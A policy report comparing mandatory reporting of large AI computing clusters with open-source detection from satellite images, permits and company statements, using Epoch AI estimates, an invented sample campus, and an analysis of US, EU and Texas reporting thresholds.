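# Mandatory Reporting of Large AI Computing Clusters Compared with Open-Source Detection

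## Self-built clusters and the two ways of learning about them

An AI computing cluster is a large group of computers that share a fast network to work together on one task. AI companies use clusters to train models and run them for users. The largest clusters draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. The most capable models need hardware on that scale, so some governments have treated clusters as a starting point for oversight. A cluster's fixed location and power supply also make it harder to hide than a model, which a company can copy or move in secret.

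An authority can learn about a cluster in two ways. The first is to require someone to report the facts. A rescinded US rule would have done this for clusters above 10^20 operations per second, the EU does it for its database of data-centre energy use, and Texas and US federal agencies do it through their electricity filings and surveys. The second is to work out the facts from satellite images, permits and company statements, as the research group Epoch AI does for its public database. The choice matters most for self-built clusters, which an AI developer owns and runs for its own use.

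### Chips, rates and megawatts

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The heat this produces requires liquid cooling inside and large cooling machinery outside, and the outdoor machinery makes big sites hard to hide.

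The usual measure of a cluster's size is its peak rate in operations per second, which is the number of accelerators multiplied by the peak rate of each. The rate depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number (16, 8 or 4). Fewer bits give a higher rate, so a figure is hard to interpret without its format. In its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes rates "with sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves those figures because most work cannot use the shortcut. Epoch AI also expresses computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit that *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. In 8-bit format, that is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second.

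A cluster's peak rate is different from the total number of operations used to train a model. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. A cluster with a peak of 2 × 10^21 operations per second could perform that many in just under three days at full speed, or in eight or nine days at a more realistic 34% of its peak. A smaller cluster could do the same work over months. An overseer can therefore use the peak rate to estimate what an owner could train in a given time, but not to determine what the owner has trained.

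The two main measures of a data centre's electrical power are IT power and facility power. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, including servers, storage and network switches. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy used by the whole facility divided by the energy used by its IT equipment over some period. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. "Peak PUE" is the same ratio for power capacity, and it tends to be a little higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Where it lacks better data, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the very large cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At 1.4, Epoch AI's breakdown implies that of every 100 MW a site can draw, about 71 MW reach the IT equipment and only about 41 MW reach the GPUs themselves, so the size of a "100 MW data centre"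 depends on whether the figure refers to facility, IT or GPU power.

### Who builds their own

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably rely mostly on machines their parent companies own, although Meta has also signed deals to rent. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of the computing power it used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but they rent out a good part of it, so that figure is not a precise measure of how much is self-built.

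Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a clear example of a self-built cluster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings that work as a single machine, with roughly 1 million planned. Meta trained its Muse models there. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated on 2 October 2026, put the site at 471 MW of IT power and 1.06 × 10^21 eight-bit operations per second.

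Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is about twice that size. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated its capacity at 946 MW of IT power and 2.20 × 10^21 eight-bit operations per second on 12 August 2026. The cluster no longer serves only its owner. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company is training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while selling capacity to Anthropic under agreements from May 2026, which either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also agreed to give Anthropic all of the older Colossus 1, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month, as Axios reported in *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

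A cluster can change from self-built to rented in a few weeks, and back again, without any construction. If operators have to report who uses a cluster only once, when the site opens, that information will soon be wrong.

### What a cloud provider would have known

The case for overseeing AI through cloud companies relies on records those companies already keep. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers do and, if necessary, cut a customer off. Much of the record-keeping would cost little, because a provider already has to know how many accelerators a customer had, and for how long, to send a bill. Multiplying the accelerator-hours by each chip's peak rate gives an upper limit on the operations the customer could have run.

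A provider can probably also tell what kind of work is running without reading anyone's code. Large training runs occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between the machines and little traffic to the outside. In one research test, software using this sort of data identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the tests covered few hardware set-ups, that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator.

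When a developer rents a cluster, it and the provider both keep records of the transaction, and both have a reason to check them because they determine the bill. A self-built cluster has the same meters as a rented one, but only the company under scrutiny reads them, and no second firm has billing records to compare them with.

Heim and colleagues close the legal side of this gap by counting internal supply as supply, so a company cannot escape a duty by saying it has no customers. The gap in evidence remains. They warn that the incentives to "collude on false reporting" are unusually strong when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from fast progress. Their warning also covers Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, so reports on some rented clusters are not much more reliable than reports on self-built ones. Still, false reporting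 is easier for a company that builds its own cluster, because it doesn't need a second company to agree and keep quiet.

Self-building has one advantage for an overseer, which is that one party sees the whole training run. A renter can spread a run over several providers or accounts so that no provider sees all of it. The owner of a self-built cluster sees everything that happens on it and could answer every question in a single report, although nobody else could answer them.

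### Six questions

Proposals for AI oversight ask for more than facts about hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the possible duties of AI companies into notice of large training runs, information about physical and cyber security, reports of large data centres and of large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. For a given cluster, an overseer would want answers to these questions:

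1. Where is it? One address may not be enough. Prometheus stretches across a whole business park, partly in weatherproof tents and partly in buildings that belong to data-centre landlords. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings with a shared hardware owner or operator as one site, as a rule of thumb if they lie less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. For a cluster the network is essential, and it is much harder to see from above than a roof.

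2. Who owns it, and who uses it? The chips, the building and the work can belong to three different companies. Outsiders find owners more easily than users: Epoch AI names a chip owner for 90% of the sites in its database and a user for 74%.

3. How much computing power does it have? The overseer needs the peak rate with its number format, or else the types and numbers of chips. Megawatts are a substitute that drifts. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every 7 months and the record for power capacity every 10, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports, so a megawatt supports more computing than it used to.

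4. When does it start? Large sites open in stages, and the stages can be steep. By Epoch AI's estimate, Prometheus went from 76 MW of IT power in mid-October 2025 to 368 MW in mid-January 2026. An authority that received one report a year could miss the whole climb until long after it was over.

5. Does it train models or serve users? The same accelerators can do both. Training on a large scale is where new and possibly dangerous abilities are likely to appear first, while the computing power that goes into serving indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast.

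6. How well is it secured? Whoever steals a trained model gets the product of an enormous investment, and can misuse it. Security is hard to arrange at this scale, since a gigawatt site can involve thousands of construction workers from many organisations. It is also hard to judge from a distance, because a photograph may show a fence and will never show how the owner protects its network.

### Declared and inferred data

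Declared data are facts that an owner, operator or customer must report by law. Inferred data are estimates that outsiders make from physical traces and public documents. Open-source detection is the use of these traces and documents to find and measure data centres.

The same document often provides both declared data and the basis for an inference. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, so the company has to declare how many it will install and how large they are. The permit form was designed to regulate exhaust fumes, not to measure computing power, but an analyst can use the declared numbers to estimate the site's power demand and, from that, infer its computing power. The inference can be wrong because backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand but is far lower at some sites.

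Even figures from a cluster's owner may need interpretation. SpaceX's filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first stage of Colossus 2. Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as the power of the GPU servers alone, so it estimates 239 MW of IT power for the same stage. A reporting form that defined its terms would have prevented this ambiguity.

Company statements that no law requires, such as Meta's account of Prometheus, count as inferred information. They are useful evidence, but a company chooses what to publish and when to stop. They can also correct an outside estimate. At the start of October 2026, Epoch AI's page on Prometheus listed the site's chips as Nvidia B300s. Later that month, Lee and colleagues wrote that the cluster runs on two Nvidia platforms, one of them built on the older GB200, with a third arriving soon. The error probably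 matters little, because in Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the same number of chips from either generation adds the same computing power. If the chips had differed more, the error could have changed the total substantially.

An owner's declaration can be exact and can cover what happens inside the building, but it is only as reliable as the owner's honesty and the wording of the question allow. An inference from open sources depends less on the owner's honesty, but it has a margin of error and provides much less information about a cluster's use and security than about its location and size.

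### The sample campus

Mandatory reporting and open-source detection are hard to compare at real sites because the true figures are seldom public. This report therefore uses an invented site, the sample campus, whose true figures are known. The campus is a self-built cluster, and the AI developer that owns it is its only user. It has eight identical buildings, each with 147 MW of facility power and 105 MW of IT power, for totals of 1,176 MW and 840 MW. The buildings hold equal shares of about 400,000 accelerators, whose combined peak is about 2 × 10^21 eight-bit operations per second, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than Colossus 2 had in August 2026.

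The developer breaks ground in January 2026 and brings two buildings into service at a time:

| Date | Buildings in service | Facility power | IT power | Accelerators (about) | Peak 8-bit operations per second (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 2 | 294 MW | 210 MW | 100,000 | 5 × 10^20 |
| 1 January 2027 | 4 | 588 MW | 420 MW | 200,000 | 1 × 10^21 |
| 1 April 2027 | 6 | 882 MW | 630 MW | 300,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
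| 1 July 2027 | 8 | 1,176 MW | 840 MW | 400,000 | 2 × 10^21 |

This report considers the campus under each regime in turn, so its location changes. It is in an EU country for the European energy database and in Texas for that state's electricity filings. Its buildings, chips and dates stay the same.

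## Measuring what satellite images, permits and company statements already show

Mandatory reporting is worthwhile only if it gives an authority facts that outsiders cannot already find, or provides facts sooner or more reliably than outsiders can. The best public measure of what outsiders can find is the database that Epoch AI opened in November 2025 with 13 large US sites. Epoch's analysts first learn that a site exists, then gather evidence about it, and finally calculate its power and computing capacity.

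### Finding a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually start with company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then look for the site in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they scanned images of Madison County, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by chance. While looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

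From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for a combination of cooling machinery around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cautions that a substation beside a data hall may serve a neighbour, and that in hot countries the substation may be indoors.

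Experts disagree about how well a search would work without a tip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, warning that even much larger data centres may look too generic to find unless the analyst already knows where they are. Choosing which images of a country to examine is harder than recognising a data centre in one of them. Epoch AI's own examples support the Federation's view, since each began with a news report, an earlier database or a known site next door.

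### Gathering the evidence

Once the analysts have an address, they can use free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to keep a rough record of construction. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution images like these arrive about every three days, although clouds can spoil them. The Sentinel-2 images, at ten metres per pixel, show land clearing and new roofs but not individual machines. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs 30 centimetres per pixel or better. Images that sharp come irregularly, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent one at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

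Permits show what the owner intends to build before construction is visible in satellite images. An application for an air-quality permit lists the backup generators, often along with the address, the owner and the number of buildings, and may include blueprints. The generators are becoming a weaker guide to peak power demand because, according to Epoch AI, the largest sites increasingly have far less backup capacity than they would need to run at full load.

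Analysts fill some of the remaining gaps with company statements, as they did for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024. By 28 June 2025, the first building had its chillers, refrigeration units with rows of fans on top. Epoch's analysts judged that building fully operational by 26 September, partly because the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live, and partly because cars were neatly parked outside it while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second building.

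In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked finished in satellite images, but fewer cars were parked outside them. In late April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of only two buildings. The analysts therefore estimated that the next two began operating in late May. If they had used only the images, they might have put the campus at twice its real capacity for two months.

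### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI's analysts compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They found that visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit, are good predictors of how much heat it can remove. They then calculate:

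IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead, a number between 1 and the peak PUE, corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove but which is not part of IT power. Suppose one building of the sample campus has 70 chillers that can each remove 1.65 MW of heat, and the overhead is 1.1. Together the chillers can remove 115.5 MW, and dividing by 1.1 gives the building's true IT power of 105 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW of facility power.

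The analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If they don't know the chip type, they infer it from what the company was buying about three months earlier. Any error in the power estimate carries over to the number of chips, and a wrong guess about the chip type adds further error.

The number of cooling units at a site indicates the maximum power it could draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60% to 80% of that capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Capacity is usually more useful to an overseer than consumption, since it limits what the owner could train.

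### How accurate the estimates are

At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. Each had two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Results are not always so close. Manufacturers' specifications would allow a unit's real capacity to be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where its analysts had another value to compare with, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. However, they had tuned the model partly on those same reference values after finding larger errors, so this range probably makes the model look more accurate than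 it is. They more cautiously estimate that 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site with a true IT power of 100 MW, four in five estimates would therefore fall between 71 and 140 MW.

Combining several sources can give a better estimate. For Abilene, the analysts had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most consistent. In September 2026, Oracle said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. According to Epoch AI, that matches the IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. The match makes the two companies' statements more credible, but it does not test the counting of fans.

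Colossus 2 is a better test, because its owner published figures after outsiders had counted its chillers. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 on 22 August 2025, enough cooling for roughly 200 MW and 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 on 8 September and also estimated 200 MW. Both estimates were about 16% below the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch AI later derived from SpaceX's filing for the first stage, though xAI may have added some cooling after these counts and before that stage started in October.

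Forecasts of dates have been less accurate than estimates of size. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene to do so in July. Its later estimates were that Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between April and June, and Abilene at the start of November. Its forecast of Colossus 2's computing capacity in 2026 was closer, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents compared with its 30 November figure of 1.475 million.

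On 27 November Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power, the same as in August. Three days later it listed 1,246 MW. The site is very unlikely to have grown by 300 MW in three days. Entries change when analysts review new evidence, so an authority that relied on the database could unknowingly use a figure that was out of date by hundreds of megawatts.

### How much of the world the database covers

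Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was about 15% in November 2025, and Epoch AI announced in September 2026 that it had reached 44%, across 86 sites.

The 46% estimate divides the computing power at the listed sites by the computing power of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. Neither figure is known exactly. Manufacturers seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number for Nvidia and AMD from their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for the results where possible. The database's coverage would be higher than 46% if true sales were lower than estimated, and lower if they were higher.

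Sales data can also help to show who owns the chips, though not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. For xAI, however, Epoch AI infers chip holdings from the company's data centres, so the two figures cannot be used to check each other.

Although the database's coverage is 46%, the chance that it misses a very large new US cluster must be far below 54%. The missing computing power includes many sites below 100 MW, most data centres that opened before 2024, and sites in countries with few public records. Epoch AI explains in *Largest AI Data Center* that it has searched hardest for the biggest sites, so there are unlikely to be many larger than those it has found. At full size, the sample campus would have ranked third by IT power in the list of 30 November 2026, just ahead of Abilene. The chance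 of missing such a site in China is harder to judge, because Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 listed in September.

Commercial trackers cover more buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's models of over 5,000 data centres outside China and more than 1,000 inside it, with tenants identified building by building. These include ordinary data centres as well as AI sites. Customers pay for the data, and outsiders cannot check most of it. This matters because published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. The trackers' coverage figures also need careful reading. SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* advertises satellite monitoring of over 95% of capacity, but that is a share of the capacity on another list, from IIR, and does not account for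 sites missing from that list.

### Where the method fails

Epoch AI's analysts applied their cooling-tower model to the large banks of fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water and so remove much less heat per fan. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 metres) wide. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power. That is just over 2 MW per fan, whereas the slightly smaller fans in Omaha handle 15 MW each.

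The new figure is based on company statements, regulatory filings, chip data and images, but not on the cooling model. Lockwood gives a separate estimate of 450 MW on a personal website, which would agree with the new figure if it refers to facility power at a peak PUE of about 1.2. The analysts caught their mistake because the answer was absurd. An error of 50% would have looked plausible and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

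The model doesn't work for some buildings because they have no obvious fans outside to count. Amazon's standard data centre is one of them, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power, but for now its analysts have to estimate such sites from other evidence.

Permits are another weak point. Some local governments publish none online, and the rules vary widely between countries, so the analysts may know little about a building before construction starts. Plans also change after permits are public. In Wisconsin, Microsoft has replaced the original design for one area with a plan for nine buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

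Even with a perfect estimate of a site's power, an outsider may not know who uses it, because AI companies often keep secret which data centres they rent and how much of each. If a company built its own cluster, an outsider can reasonably guess that the company is also the user, but that guess fails once the company rents out capacity, as SpaceX did at Colossus 2.

### Checking companies' claims

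Anyone can dispute an open-source estimate, which is an advantage over confidential declarations. The data in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) are free to download and reuse, and the group also publishes its calculations for individual sites. The licence covers the measurements but not the commercial satellite images, so a critic who wants to recount a site's cooling fans may still have to buy the images.

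The same evidence can expose a company's exaggerations. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at xAI's Colossus 2, a site that Musk had put at 1 GW (*Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*). In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman data centre were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations, and judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not an independent test of the cooling model, but the comparison of dates does not depend on that model.

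Exhaust is another sign of activity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (August 2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour, to detect pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The paper tracked the pollution as it rose to levels far higher than expected from the permit. This technique could help date the start of operations, which is hard to see in pictures of a finished building, but it works only where a large plant burns fuel for the site.

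### Estimating a cluster where no reporting law applies

Outsiders can also study clusters that a country would never declare to them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones have nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers than the rest, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

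To find out which of the four buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that spinning fans leave in some satellite images. Three buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the fourth will start in December 2026, based on a local government announcement. It puts the other three at 170 MW in total, a figure reduced to reflect reports that only about 76% of the district's racks are occupied.

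Cottier and Bye infer from Huawei's chip sales that the campus has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper bound is almost four times the lower. An estimate this uncertain would be a poor basis for enforcing a legal threshold, but it is good enough to compare the campus with the world's largest, since even 141,000 H100-equivalents is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity in August 2026.

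### What outsiders would see of the sample campus

Suppose the sample campus is in the United States and gets its power from the grid, and its builders clear the land in January 2026. A free satellite image would show the bare ground within days, or within weeks in cloudy weather. Somebody would still have to know where to look, most likely from a permit application or a local news report.

Later stages are easier to date. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operations. Abilene's first building had its chillers about three months before it was fully operational. Counting back from the true opening dates gives this timetable:

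| Buildings | Roofs finished | Cooling units in place | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Early May 2026 | Early July 2026 | 1 October 2026 |
| 3 and 4 | Early August 2026 | Early October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| 5 and 6 | Early November 2026 | Early January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 7 and 8 | Early February 2027 | Early April 2027 | 1 July 2027 |

An analyst who bought a sharp satellite image in April 2027 could count the cooling units for the whole campus three months before the last two buildings opened. An estimate based on those units would have an 80% chance of falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power of 840 MW, or between 600 and 1,176 MW. Measuring all eight buildings instead of one would not narrow the range much, because the buildings are identical and an analyst who misjudged one chiller would misjudge them all in the same direction.

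The upper limit happens to equal the campus's true facility power. If a news report gave "1,176 MW" without specifying the kind of power, the figure could be correct or 40% too high. A permit listing the generators, or a statement from the owner, might resolve the ambiguity, as similar evidence did at Abilene.

All of this would be available without any legal power over the owner. If the owner answered honestly, a reporting form limited to an address and a number of megawatts would replace the range with a single figure but add little else.

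## Setting the threshold for a report: 10^20 operations per second

A reporting duty needs a threshold that determines which clusters owners must report. The US government has written one twice. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set an interim threshold and told the Commerce Department to define a lasting one. Commerce published its draft on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump rescinded the order before the draft took effect, but both texts are useful to anyone who has to define a large AI cluster in law.

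| Condition | Order, 2023 | Commerce draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | All machines in a single data centre | None |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak rate | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Type of work | "for training AI" | "for AI training" |
| Sparsity | No rule | Excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | No rule | Two operations |
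| Number format | No rule | No rule |

### What makes a set of machines a cluster

Both texts define a cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected" by a fast network. Machines in a data centre seldom connect directly to each other. Each plugs into a switch, which plugs into other switches. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to a switch and the switch has a fast link to machine B, A and B are in the same cluster. Without that word, the owner of 50,000 accelerators could claim to have thousands of tiny clusters.

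Network equipment comes in standard speeds, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 billion bits per second (Gbit/s), so raising the minimum from "over 100" to "over 300" leaves out networks of 200 Gbit/s links. Neither text specifies whether the minimum applies to each port or to a server's ports combined. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports would fall short of the draft's minimum if speed were measured per port, but would pass, at 1,600 Gbit/s, if the ports were counted together. An owner could exploit this ambiguity to build a huge cluster without having to report it.

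The texts also differ on who must report. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. The draft replaced possession with "coming into possession". Read literally, this leaves out an owner who finished a cluster before the rule began and has no plans to expand it. Commerce probably didn't intend this, since the draft's introduction lists companies that "have developed" clusters among those that would report.

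The peak rate in both texts is a "theoretical maximum", so it depends only on the number and type of chips. An owner can calculate it without running a test, and can't lower it by leaving machines idle.

The phrase "for AI training" is less clear. It most naturally refers to the rate the chips could reach on training calculations, whatever they are used for now. But an owner who runs a cluster only to serve users could argue that it isn't "for" training. "Capable of AI training" would have been safer wording.

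### How to count an operation

Chips running neural networks spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. They do both in a single step called a multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C. The draft counts this step as two operations, as is standard in the industry. An owner who counted it as one would report half as many operations per second for the same cluster.

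Sparsity doubles the rated speed of Nvidia's chips, because they can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four numbers are zero. Epoch AI notes that an H100 is rated at 3.958 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and 1.979 × 10^15 without it. The draft requires the figure without sparsity.

Neither text specifies the number format. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit format as in 8-bit, so the threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit format and 101,000 in 16-bit. An owner of 60,000 H100s would have to report only if the threshold refers to 8-bit operations.

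The order left all three questions open, so an owner could have put the threshold anywhere from about 25,000 H100s (8-bit, with sparsity) to about 202,000 (16-bit, without sparsity, counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation). The draft settled two of the three questions, which narrowed this eightfold range to a twofold one.

The remaining range is wider for newer chips. A GPU of Nvidia's GB200 generation performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format, half as many in 16-bit and twice as many in 4-bit. The threshold could therefore be 20,000 GPUs if measured in 8-bit, 40,000 in 16-bit or 10,000 in 4-bit. The words "for AI training" suggest the 8-bit figure, because Epoch AI believes that most of the leading developers' training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, while 4-bit is more common for serving users. But if developers began training in 4-bit, the threshold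 would fall to 10,000 GPUs without any change in the law.

Product names can cause another twofold error. Strictly, a "GB200" is a unit containing two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 36 of these units, or 72 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A reporting form should ask for the number of GPUs.

### From chips to megawatts

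An authority that knows only a site's power supply has to convert the threshold into megawatts. A September copy of Epoch AI's data, published by Globaia (2026), lists 12,963 H100s that need 19 MW of IT power at a Microsoft site in San Antonio, Texas, or about 1.47 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. At a site in Norway that the cloud company CoreWeave uses, 20,096 B200s need 42 MW, or 2.09 kilowatts each. These ratios come largely from Epoch AI's formulas rather than meter readings, but the stock-market filing for Colossus 2 supports the second one. Epoch AI derived a figure of 239 MW from the filing, which is 2.17 kilowatts for each of the 110,000 GPUs.

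The table applies these ratios to the threshold. For facility power, it uses Epoch AI's usual range for peak PUE, 1.2 to 1.4.

| Chip and number format | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 148 MW | 178–207 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | 74 MW | 89–104 MW |
| B200, 16-bit | 40,000 | 84 MW | 100–117 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 20,000 | 42 MW | 50–59 MW |
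| B200, 4-bit | 10,000 | 21 MW | 25–29 MW |

The IT power needed to reach the threshold varies sevenfold across the table. H100s need half as much power to reach it in 8-bit format as in 16-bit format, and B200s need little more than half of the H100s' 8-bit figure.

The CoreWeave site in Norway is just above the threshold, at 1.005 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit format. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost about $1.6 billion to build, so at this level the duty to report would affect only owners with very large budgets. The performance figure assumes that CoreWeave rents all 42 MW of the building. If it rented 41 MW, the cluster would be below the threshold. Outside observers can't determine from open sources which side of the threshold such a cluster is on, but the owner could by counting its chips.

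The first two buildings of the sample campus have about 100,000 accelerators and a peak of 5 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit format, five times the threshold. In 16-bit format, their peak would still be two and a half times the threshold. In 8-bit format, the campus would reach the threshold with only 20,000 of the 50,000 accelerators in its first building.

### The US, EU and Texas thresholds on one scale

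The EU and Texas set their thresholds in units of power because their rules are about energy. The EU's reporting duty starts at 500 kW of installed IT power, and Texas's rules for connecting large customers to the grid start at 75 MW of demand at one site. The White House's July 2025 order to speed up construction, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, also defines AI data centres by power, as facilities that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI.

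| Threshold | IT power | Facility power | 8-bit operations per second, if all H100s | 8-bit operations per second, if all B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 500 kW | 0.5 MW | 0.6–0.7 MW | 7 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| US cluster rule, 10^20 | 42–74 MW | 50–104 MW | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Texas, 75 MW | 54–63 MW | 75 MW | 0.7–0.8 × 10^20 | 1.3–1.5 × 10^20 |
| US permitting order, 100 MW | 71–83 MW | 100 MW | 1.0–1.1 × 10^20 | 1.7–2.0 × 10^20 |

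The EU threshold is about a hundredth of the US one in computing power, and four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would be enough to exceed it. It therefore covers many data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The full sample campus would have 1,680 times the threshold's computing power.

The US and Texas thresholds are close together, and which is stricter depends on the chips. A cluster of H100s would reach Texas's threshold of 75 MW before it reached the US threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of B200s would reach the US threshold first, at 50 to 59 MW.

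Newer chips reach the US threshold with even less power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips at the Anthropic Lake Mariner site, with 210 MW of IT power and the computing power of 293,000 H100s. At those ratios, a cluster would reach the threshold with about 21,700 TPUs and 36 MW. The log's figures for a planned site in Cedar Rapids imply that one Nvidia Rubin chip has the computing power of nearly nine H100s, so fewer than 6,000 Rubin chips would reach the threshold.

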